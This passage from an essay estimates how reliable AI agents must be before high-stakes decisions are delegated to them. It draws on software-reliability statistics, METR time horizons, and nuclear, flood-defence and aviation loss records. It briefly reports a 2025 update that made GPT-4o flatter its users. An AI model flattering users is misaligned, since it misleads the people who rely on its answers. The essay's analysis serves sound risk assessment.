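Largest permissible stake = cn/3

The stake can therefore rise only in proportion to the clean record. At a tolerance of $10, a record of 6,000 decisions supports a stake of $20,000, and doubling the stake takes another 6,000 clean decisions. If the company makes 40,000 clean decisions a year, the limit rises by about $133,000 each year. Because this growth is linear, stakes that keep doubling at regular intervals will eventually exceed the limit.

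If volume grows exponentially, the record eventually grows at the same rate. The stake can then grow at that rate too without raising the loss per decision, but the loss per year still rises. When volume doubles every 8.3 months, as pull requests did at the company that He and colleagues studied, all past decisions equal about one year's work at the current volume. The upper bound is then about three errors a year, no matter how long the record is. If a company wanted to keep its yearly loss below a fixed amount, this evidence would not justify raising the stake.

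### What breaks a clean record

The rule of three assumes that future decisions resemble the tested ones, and a new version of the model breaks that assumption. If the company with 40,000 decisions a year changes models every four months, each version handles only about 13,300 decisions. Even after decades of operation, the lowest upper bound on the error rate that the company can reach is one in 4,400, which supports a stake of $44,000.

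Some evidence of a system's reliability can still apply after an upgrade. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use the safe operation of one version of self-driving software to support claims about the next. These methods require grounds for believing that the change was an improvement. A new version can be worse, as happened with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

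Harder, higher-stakes decisions also have to be tested separately. If only 1% of 3,000 error-free decisions had high stakes, the company has just 30 relevant trials, and the upper bound on its high-stakes error rate is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000 decisions. Naam found a gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies, which suggests that changed conditions can matter as much.

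Correlated trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. METR runs each agent six times on every task, which gives 1,368 runs on 228 tasks. If errors in repeated runs have a correlation of 0.80, as Chen found for repeated samples from one model, the 1,368 runs provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. Even a perfect score would then give an upper bound of 1.1% on the error rate, rather than the 0.2% it would give if all the runs were independent.

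The person or program that checks the answers also has to recognise errors. A checker that misses half of them at random doubles the number of trials needed. If it always misses a certain kind of error, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

### The 1993 results on very reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

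Developers usually repair software as they test it, and statistical models can project future improvement. Butler and Finelli found that testing would still take too long. In one program, repairs had cut the share of inputs that caused failures from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

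Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions and can run much faster in a test than in use. If a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the target rate falls to 1.3 years. At one decision a month, it falls to 16 days. Many decisions that companies delegate to AI are this infrequent, but Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

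Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what people believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate:

Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Anyone who claims much higher reliability than this must rely on a strong prior belief, and Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify that belief.

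A developer's good reputation adds little evidence that an error rate is low enough. If a method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, the next one has a 92% chance of success (11/12) by the same reasoning, which is far short of near-certainty. Long debugging also has diminishing returns, because testers find the common faults early. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

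In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their earlier message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the simulation and the checking could be trusted. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can practically collect.

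### Building confidence from past operation

An operator may only need to know that the next stage of use will probably go well, not that a system will be safe for its whole life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles. It starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often the system would fail if it did have one.

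After n clean decisions, the chance of a mishap in the next kn decisions is at most the largest value of:

(1 − P)(h − h^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)h)

Here h is the chance that a fault would have stayed hidden during the first n decisions. A fault that fails often would have appeared by now, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably stay hidden, so the worst case lies in between. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst fault has about a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and an 11% chance of staying hidden through the next 5n decisions as well. The operator can then be 94% confident that those 5n decisions will pass without a mishap, while an observer with no prior knowledge could be only 17% confident.

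Most of that confidence comes from the prior belief, which the clean record raises only from 90% to 94%. The record contributes more when the operator needs confidence about fewer future decisions. To be 95% confident about another n decisions, an operator needs a prior of only 82%, and to be equally confident about the next n/5 decisions, a prior of 50%.

This confidence covers a shorter period when a fleet is growing. With k at 5, one clean year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 1.45 years for a fleet that adds vehicles at a constant rate. If operation doubled every 8.3 months, the period would stay at about 21 months no matter how long the clean record became. An operator can therefore limit its risk by slowing expansion until it has more evidence.

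Prior evidence can also reduce the testing needed to support a long-term claim. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis in which 69 million miles are enough if someone is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that target.

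The approach answers part of the 1993 objection, but its conditions are strict. The system and its use must stay the same or change only for the better, and past operation must be a fair sample of future operation. Bishop and colleagues note that a summer of driving is little evidence of how a car will perform in winter. A single mishap also disproves the claim that the system has no fault.

Language-model agents don't meet that last condition in ordinary work, since they regularly make mistakes. The method better suits simple safeguards around them, such as a program that blocks payments above a fixed amount. Bishop and colleagues similarly say that a simple vehicle safety monitor in a controlled environment might plausibly have no dangerous fault, while a complete self-driving system on public roads probably does.

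### Why METR does not report 99% time horizons

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons, but not 99% horizons. Tasks that agents almost always complete are very short, which makes it hard to design them and to measure how long people take to do them. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This agrees with the rule of three, by which 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate.

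The benchmark would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

Fitting a curve to the existing results does not avoid the problem, because the answer depends more on the choice of curve as the required success rate rises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative assumptions lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%, but raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At 99%, the horizons from the Weibull and logistic curves that Ord compared differ by a factor of 20.

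That disagreement affects how much a company can safely delegate. Suppose the logistic curve gives an error rate of 1% on 10-minute tasks. If the Weibull curve is right and k is 0.6, the error rate is about 6%, and the permissible stake is a sixth as large. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% and 80% horizons. That may be right, but the stake limit depends on the level of the 99% horizon, and the trend doesn't determine where that level starts.

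Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing an agent on their own short tasks instead of extrapolating from long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recommends measuring how reliably an agent completes each step of the work it will do. It also advises allowing a margin below the simple projection, because the tested agents became more likely to fail as tasks went on.

### How many nines an agent needs

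In *New Paper*, an article about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five "nines", or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, though they acknowledge they could be wrong about this. Below that level, they think it still matters whether an agent's failures are predictable.

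The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stake. If the tolerable expected loss is $10 per decision, a $500 decision needs 98% accuracy, a $10,000 decision needs 99.9%, and a $1 million decision needs 99.999%. Checking the agent's work lowers the requirement. If reviewers catch 95% of errors, an agent with 98% accuracy lets through no more errors than an unchecked agent with 99.9%. In their full study, Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy.

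Their doubt about progress is harder to assess. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If the same is true of accuracy and progress stays steady, each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same time. On METR's trend with k at 0.6, that is about two years for tasks of fixed length, so an agent with 99% accuracy today would reach 99.9% in about two years and 99.999% in about six. The error rate may have a floor that would prevent this, but nobody has enough data at these levels to tell.

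A commenter on *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* argues that a 95% horizon would understate AI progress, because people don't usually aim for such high reliability either. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether an agent can replace a person at ordinary work. It is weaker for a payment system or a hospital pharmacy, where organisations add second checks because individual people are not reliable enough.

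Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is 99.999% reliable (at most one error in 100,000 tasks) takes about 300,000 independent trials without an error. Repeated runs of the same task add no evidence if they always give the same result. In that case, an agent that passed all 26 of Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks every time could still have an error rate of 11% at the same confidence level.

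### What can stand in for counting failures

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that proofs can contain mistakes, and that they only show that a system meets its written specification, which may not match the real world. Nobody can write a complete specification of an honest insurance claim. It is much easier to specify that no payment above $10,000 goes out without a second approval, and to prove that a system follows that rule.

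Doubt about the argument itself limits what any proof or analysis can establish. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a safety case that claims a failure probability of one in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true probability is one in 100, the overall probability is:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The failure probability claimed by the main argument hardly affects the overall probability. A more modest backup argument can help much more. If other evidence shows that the failure probability would be one in 10,000 even if the main argument failed, the overall probability drops to about one in 100,000. Doubts about the main argument are realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a costly safety assessment can be.

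A company can multiply the error rates of an agent and its checker to find how often both fail together, but only if their failures are independent. If each then fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million. The company could test each with 3,000 trials instead of testing the pair with 3 million. But the errors of leading models are correlated, even between models from different companies, so such a pair would fail together far more often.

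Butler and Finelli showed that a moderate amount of testing cannot establish that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote on each action, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would be about 300 times less reliable than its designers believed, yet a century of testing would have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

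Limiting the harm an error can cause avoids the need to show that errors are extremely rare. The testing needed is 3x/c error-free decisions, where x is the largest loss from one error and c is the acceptable expected loss per decision. If c is $10, an insurer that lowers the largest claim its agent can settle from $1 million to $20,000 needs 6,000 error-free decisions instead of 300,000. The limit works only if it is enforced outside the agent and also covers the total loss from many small errors.

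Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines from nuclear regulators in the United Kingdom similarly did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers therefore needed separate safety systems to meet stricter targets. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise advised designers of life-critical systems not to make safety depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

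## Nuclear power, flood defences and air travel: what happened as failures became rarer

AI agents are too new for anyone to know how decades of falling error rates affect losses. Older technologies have longer records, with mixed results. Nuclear accidents became rarer and usually cheaper, but a handful of disasters account for most of their cost. Levees make floods rarer, which encourages people to build on the land they protect, so the next flood does more damage. In air travel, total deaths fell while the number of passengers multiplied.

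### Nuclear accidents before and after Three Mile Island

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014. It counts any unintentional event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, including events at mines and fuel plants. The cost of each accident includes property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Small accidents often go unreported, so most of the analysis uses only those that cost more than $20 million in 2013 dollars.

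The fitted rate of these costlier accidents fell from about 1.6 per 100 reactors a year in 1970 to between 0.2 and 0.3 in 2014. The 2014 rate is roughly one accident a year across the world's 388 operating reactors. Most of the improvement came early, and the decline since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is not statistically significant.

The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Wheatley and his co-authors suggest that the industry's response to the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania may explain the change. Operators introduced control-room simulators, risk models for individual plants and new emergency procedures.

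The largest losses, however, increased. Before 1980, the frequency of very large losses fell quickly with their size. After 1980, the costs fit a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about 0.55, so an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost an estimated $166 billion, nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

The study lists the costs of the 15 largest accidents, which is enough to put limits on the averages. Accidents that cost more than $20 million averaged between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion before 1980, and between $3.7 billion and $4.3 billion afterwards. The average therefore rose at least threefold while the median fell.

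Accidents per reactor were about 2.8 times as frequent in the 1970s as from 1980 to 2014. Even so, the loss per reactor-year after 1980 was 1.1 to 1.8 times its earlier level. Without Fukushima, it would have fallen by 37% to 74%. Nuclear power therefore supports the argument that losses can rise as failures become rarer only if Fukushima is included.

The expected future loss depends just as heavily on the assumed cost of accidents that have not happened. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average yearly loss of about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima did, and $4 billion to $5.4 billion if the worst possible accident costs ten times as much.

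### Objections to the nuclear figures

The evidence about disasters comes from very few events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents that damaged a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. The 2015 study estimates a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, with "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

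Disasters also may not follow the same curve as smaller accidents. Sornette calls extreme events that depart from the curve "dragon kings". They could arise if an accident gets out of control and sets off further failures. The four largest radiation releases form a separate cluster (p = 0.04), but the evidence that the costliest accidents do so is weaker (p-values around 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that its tests lose power on the 20 largest losses. If that conclusion is right, a curve fitted to ordinary accidents understates the danger of disasters.

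Better reporting could explain part of the fall in the median. If operators disclosed more of their cheaper accidents after 1980, the median recorded cost would fall even if nothing else had changed. The $20 million threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it. Reporting may also differ between countries, since the recorded rate was three times as high in North America as in Western Europe and the researchers relied partly on English-language newspapers.

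The cost estimates have changed greatly. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) gives the figures from a later version of the analysis, which covers 216 events. Two of the original researchers then helped build a new database of 870 events at civilian facilities, with official sources for over 90% of the events. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the new database as much higher in quality than the earlier one.

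| Accident | 2015 estimate | 2016 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |

The 2018 estimate for Three Mile Island is so high because it includes $100 billion to $200 billion of safety improvements that the accident prompted at other plants. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that one could leave these out because they were beneficial. About 65% of their Fukushima estimate is for replacing lost electricity and upgrading plants, while harm to life and health accounts for less than 10%. The loss from an accident therefore depends partly on how people respond to it.

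These revisions lower Fukushima's share of all damage from about 60% to a third in the 2016 figures, where Chernobyl accounts for half. But a few accidents still account for most of the damage. Two make up 83% of the total in the 2016 figures, and three make up almost 80% in the 2018 database. Leaving out the safety improvements after Three Mile Island would reduce the 2018 share only to about 74%.

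Cost is also a poor guide to how close a plant came to disaster. In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to a seal. The fire disabled safety equipment but did not cause a meltdown. The 2018 database lists a total cost of $32 billion to $54 billion, mostly for changes at other plants. In 2011, the tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away. Daini avoided an accident partly because one of its external power lines still worked. An analyst who looked only at major losses would miss this warning about Daini's four reactors.

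Engineers had estimated these risks by listing possible sequences of failures and multiplying their probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* reports that this method predicted a thin tail of large losses and underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by about a hundredfold. Specialists reply that many such analyses covered only faults inside the plant or only normal operation, so they were never meant to measure the whole risk. This is a defence of the method, but it doesn't justify using the results as estimates of total risk. Even in the United States, the plants' models had omitted 30% of the significant warning events recorded from 2000 to 2010.

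Hakner reports that the researchers did not compare nuclear power with other energy sources, so these figures do not show that it is more dangerous than the alternatives. Their 2015 study cites an estimate that fine-particle air pollution kills 7 million people a year, and names coal as the leading source of those particles. A country that replaced its reactors with coal plants might avoid a small chance of nuclear disaster but suffer larger, steadier losses from air pollution.

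### How levees can increase flood losses

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. The "levee effect" occurs when people feel safer behind one and build more on the land it protects. The new buildings add to the damage if a flood still gets through. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) credits the idea to the geographer Gilbert White, who wrote about it in 1945.

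A hypothetical town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain. Floods come once in ten years on average and do $100,000 of damage to each house. Building there instead of on higher ground would save a household $2,000 a year, but the expected flood damage is $10,000 a year, so nobody else builds there.

The town then builds a levee that cuts the chance of a flood to 1 in 100 a year. Expected damage per house drops to $1,000 a year, which makes building houses worthwhile, and their number starts to grow by 8% a year.

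| Time | Houses | Cost of one flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | 1,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Just after | 1,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 15 years later | 3,170 | $317 million | $3.2 million |
| 30 years later | 10,060 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 40 years later | 21,720 | $2.2 billion | $22 million |

The levee keeps working as designed, and floods remain a tenth as frequent as before. But expected losses return to their old level after about 30 years and then exceed it. The town has a 74% chance of having no flood in those 30 years, in which case its records would show only that losses had stopped.

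As with delegation, the larger expected loss may still be worth accepting. After 40 years, the residents are about $30 million a year better off than before the levee, not counting construction costs. But if disaster relief covered much of the damage, people might build even where the expected damage exceeded what they saved by building there.

The planning scholar Raymond Burby called this problem the "safe development paradox", and its best-known example is New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, the federal government paid for stronger defences, and development spread across low ground to the east. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina breached the defences and flooded about 80% of the city. Katrina shows how large the potential losses behind a levee can become, but not how much of the development there happened because of the levee. Some of the houses would probably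 have been built anyway, and flaws in the defences made the flood worse.

Measuring the effect elsewhere is difficult for the same reason. Governments have more reason to protect places that are already growing, so fast growth behind a levee does not prove that the levee caused it. A fair test would compare protected land with similar unprotected land, before and after the levee's construction.

The effect is also avoidable. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) says only that levees "can" increase development, and that local policies and individual decisions also affect how much a flood can damage. If the hypothetical town had banned new houses on the flood plain, its levee would have permanently cut expected losses by 90%. If it had allowed some building, expected losses would have stayed below their old level as long as the number of houses grew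 less than tenfold.

Even that limit holds only if the levee keeps its original level of protection. Rising seas and sinking land can make floods more likely. If the yearly chance in the hypothetical town doubled to 1 in 50, five times as many houses would be enough to bring the loss back to its old level.

### Why air travel deaths fell as passengers multiplied

Air travel is the clearest counterexample. MIT News' *Study* reports research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra showing that a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

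IndexMundi's *World*, which reproduces official statistics, lists 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.56 billion in 2019. Passenger numbers therefore doubled about every 12.6 years, more slowly than the risk fell, which halved about every 9 years. Expected deaths, calculated by multiplying passengers by risk, fell from roughly 890 in 1970 to 330 in 2019. If passenger numbers had doubled every eight years, expected deaths would have risen despite the same improvement in safety.

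Counts of actual deaths are consistent with this. Hayes, of the aviation data company Cirium, gives yearly averages for passengers killed in airline accidents. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Period | Passenger deaths per year | Passengers carried per death | Implied passengers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 1,000 | 1.8 million | 1.8 billion |
| 2000s | 680 | 3.5 million | 2.4 billion |
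| 2010s | 304 | 12.9 million | 3.9 billion |
| 2020–2024 | 137 | 27 million | 3.7 billion |

Between the first and last periods, the number of passengers doubled, the risk of death per passenger fell 15-fold and deaths fell by about 86%. The drop in travel during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 does not explain this result. At the latest rate, 5 billion passengers would mean about 185 deaths a year, compared with almost 2,800 at the rate of the 1990s.

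Accident counts show the same pattern. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2006–2015 with 2016–2025. Departures rose by 22%, but the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%, so the number of fatal accidents dropped by about half.

Yearly deaths from air crashes rose before they fell. *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021* reports that about as many people died each year in the 2010s as in the 1930s, when far fewer people flew. Deaths were much higher in the 1990s than in the 2010s, so they must have risen between the 1930s and the 1990s. Someone who studied only that period could have concluded that deaths would keep rising as aircraft became safer.

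Deaths can also rise against the trend in a single year. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports that airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. Deaths had already risen from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025).

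The number of air travel deaths in 2025 depends on what each organisation counts. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 394 deaths on board, about twice its five-year average of 198. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) includes smaller aircraft and counts 420 deaths on board and 33 on the ground. Boeing lists 67 deaths on board because it left out the Air India crash, whose cause investigators had not yet classified. These differences matter for a single year but are too small to reverse a decline over several decades.

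Barnett credits technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators, although his study did not test these explanations. Progress was also uneven. In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best.

Keeping air travel safe takes continued work. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that demand and complexity are growing faster than the systems that manage airspace. Investigators had published final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and on 41% of the fatal ones, so the accidents the industry could learn most from are less likely to have a published explanation.

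### Why the results differed

In each case, failures became less frequent, but the other factors in the expected loss behaved differently.

| Factor | Nuclear power | Flood defences | Air travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of failure | Fell, then levelled off | Falls when a levee goes up | Kept falling for five decades |
| Volume | Reactors increased until about 1990, then held steady | Chances for a flood stay the same | Passengers rose about 15-fold |
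| Typical stake | Median cost fell 3.5-fold | Rises with building | One life per passenger |
| Largest losses | Became far more costly | Grow with the protected area | Usually a few hundred deaths at most |
| Total expected loss | Rise or fall depends on Fukushima | Rises if building outpaces protection | Fell |

Air travel succeeded in large part because safety improved quickly, but also because a single crash can do only limited harm. It can kill the people on board and some on the ground, and safer engineering does not change that limit much. Larger aircraft put more people at risk on each flight but need fewer flights to carry the same number of passengers, so if the chance of a crash per flight stays the same, doubling the size of every aircraft leaves expected deaths unchanged. Levees have no such offset, because every new house behind a levee adds to the damage if it fails.

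Aircraft failures also tend to happen separately. Even when thousands of aircraft share a design fault, they rarely crash on the same day, which gives regulators time to react. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the whole fleet. By contrast, one tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima, and one breach can flood every house behind a levee before anyone can learn from the first losses.

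Routine AI work resembles air travel in some ways. An agent that processes invoices makes many similar decisions, most of its errors are small and separate, and people can learn from them. If the company using the agent also limits the size of each payment, its losses could fall for the same reasons that deaths in air travel did.

But AI use has been growing faster relative to its improvement than air travel did. Passenger numbers grew at about 71% of the rate at which risk fell. If AI error rates halve every 7.2 months, the corresponding figure is 87% for the software company whose pull requests doubled every 8.3 months, and 129% for the general usage index that doubled every 5.6 months. At 129%, the number of errors rises even if no task becomes more consequential.

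The levee effect most closely matches how people decide what to delegate. In both cases, people see fewer failures and respond by exposing more to the next one, and the losses often fall on other people. The comparison is too pessimistic in that a levee stays much the same after construction, while AI models keep improving. It may be too optimistic about how quickly exposure grows, because a town takes decades to fill a flood plain with houses, while a company can give an agent access to all its accounts in an afternoon.

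Nuclear power is a weaker match for the delegation argument, because the accident data do not show that operators took on larger stakes as a result of reactors becoming safer. It resembles the AI case in its pattern of losses. A few accidents caused most of the losses, and a fall in ordinary accidents gave little information about those few. This is most relevant to AI systems that control critical equipment or run as many copies of one model.
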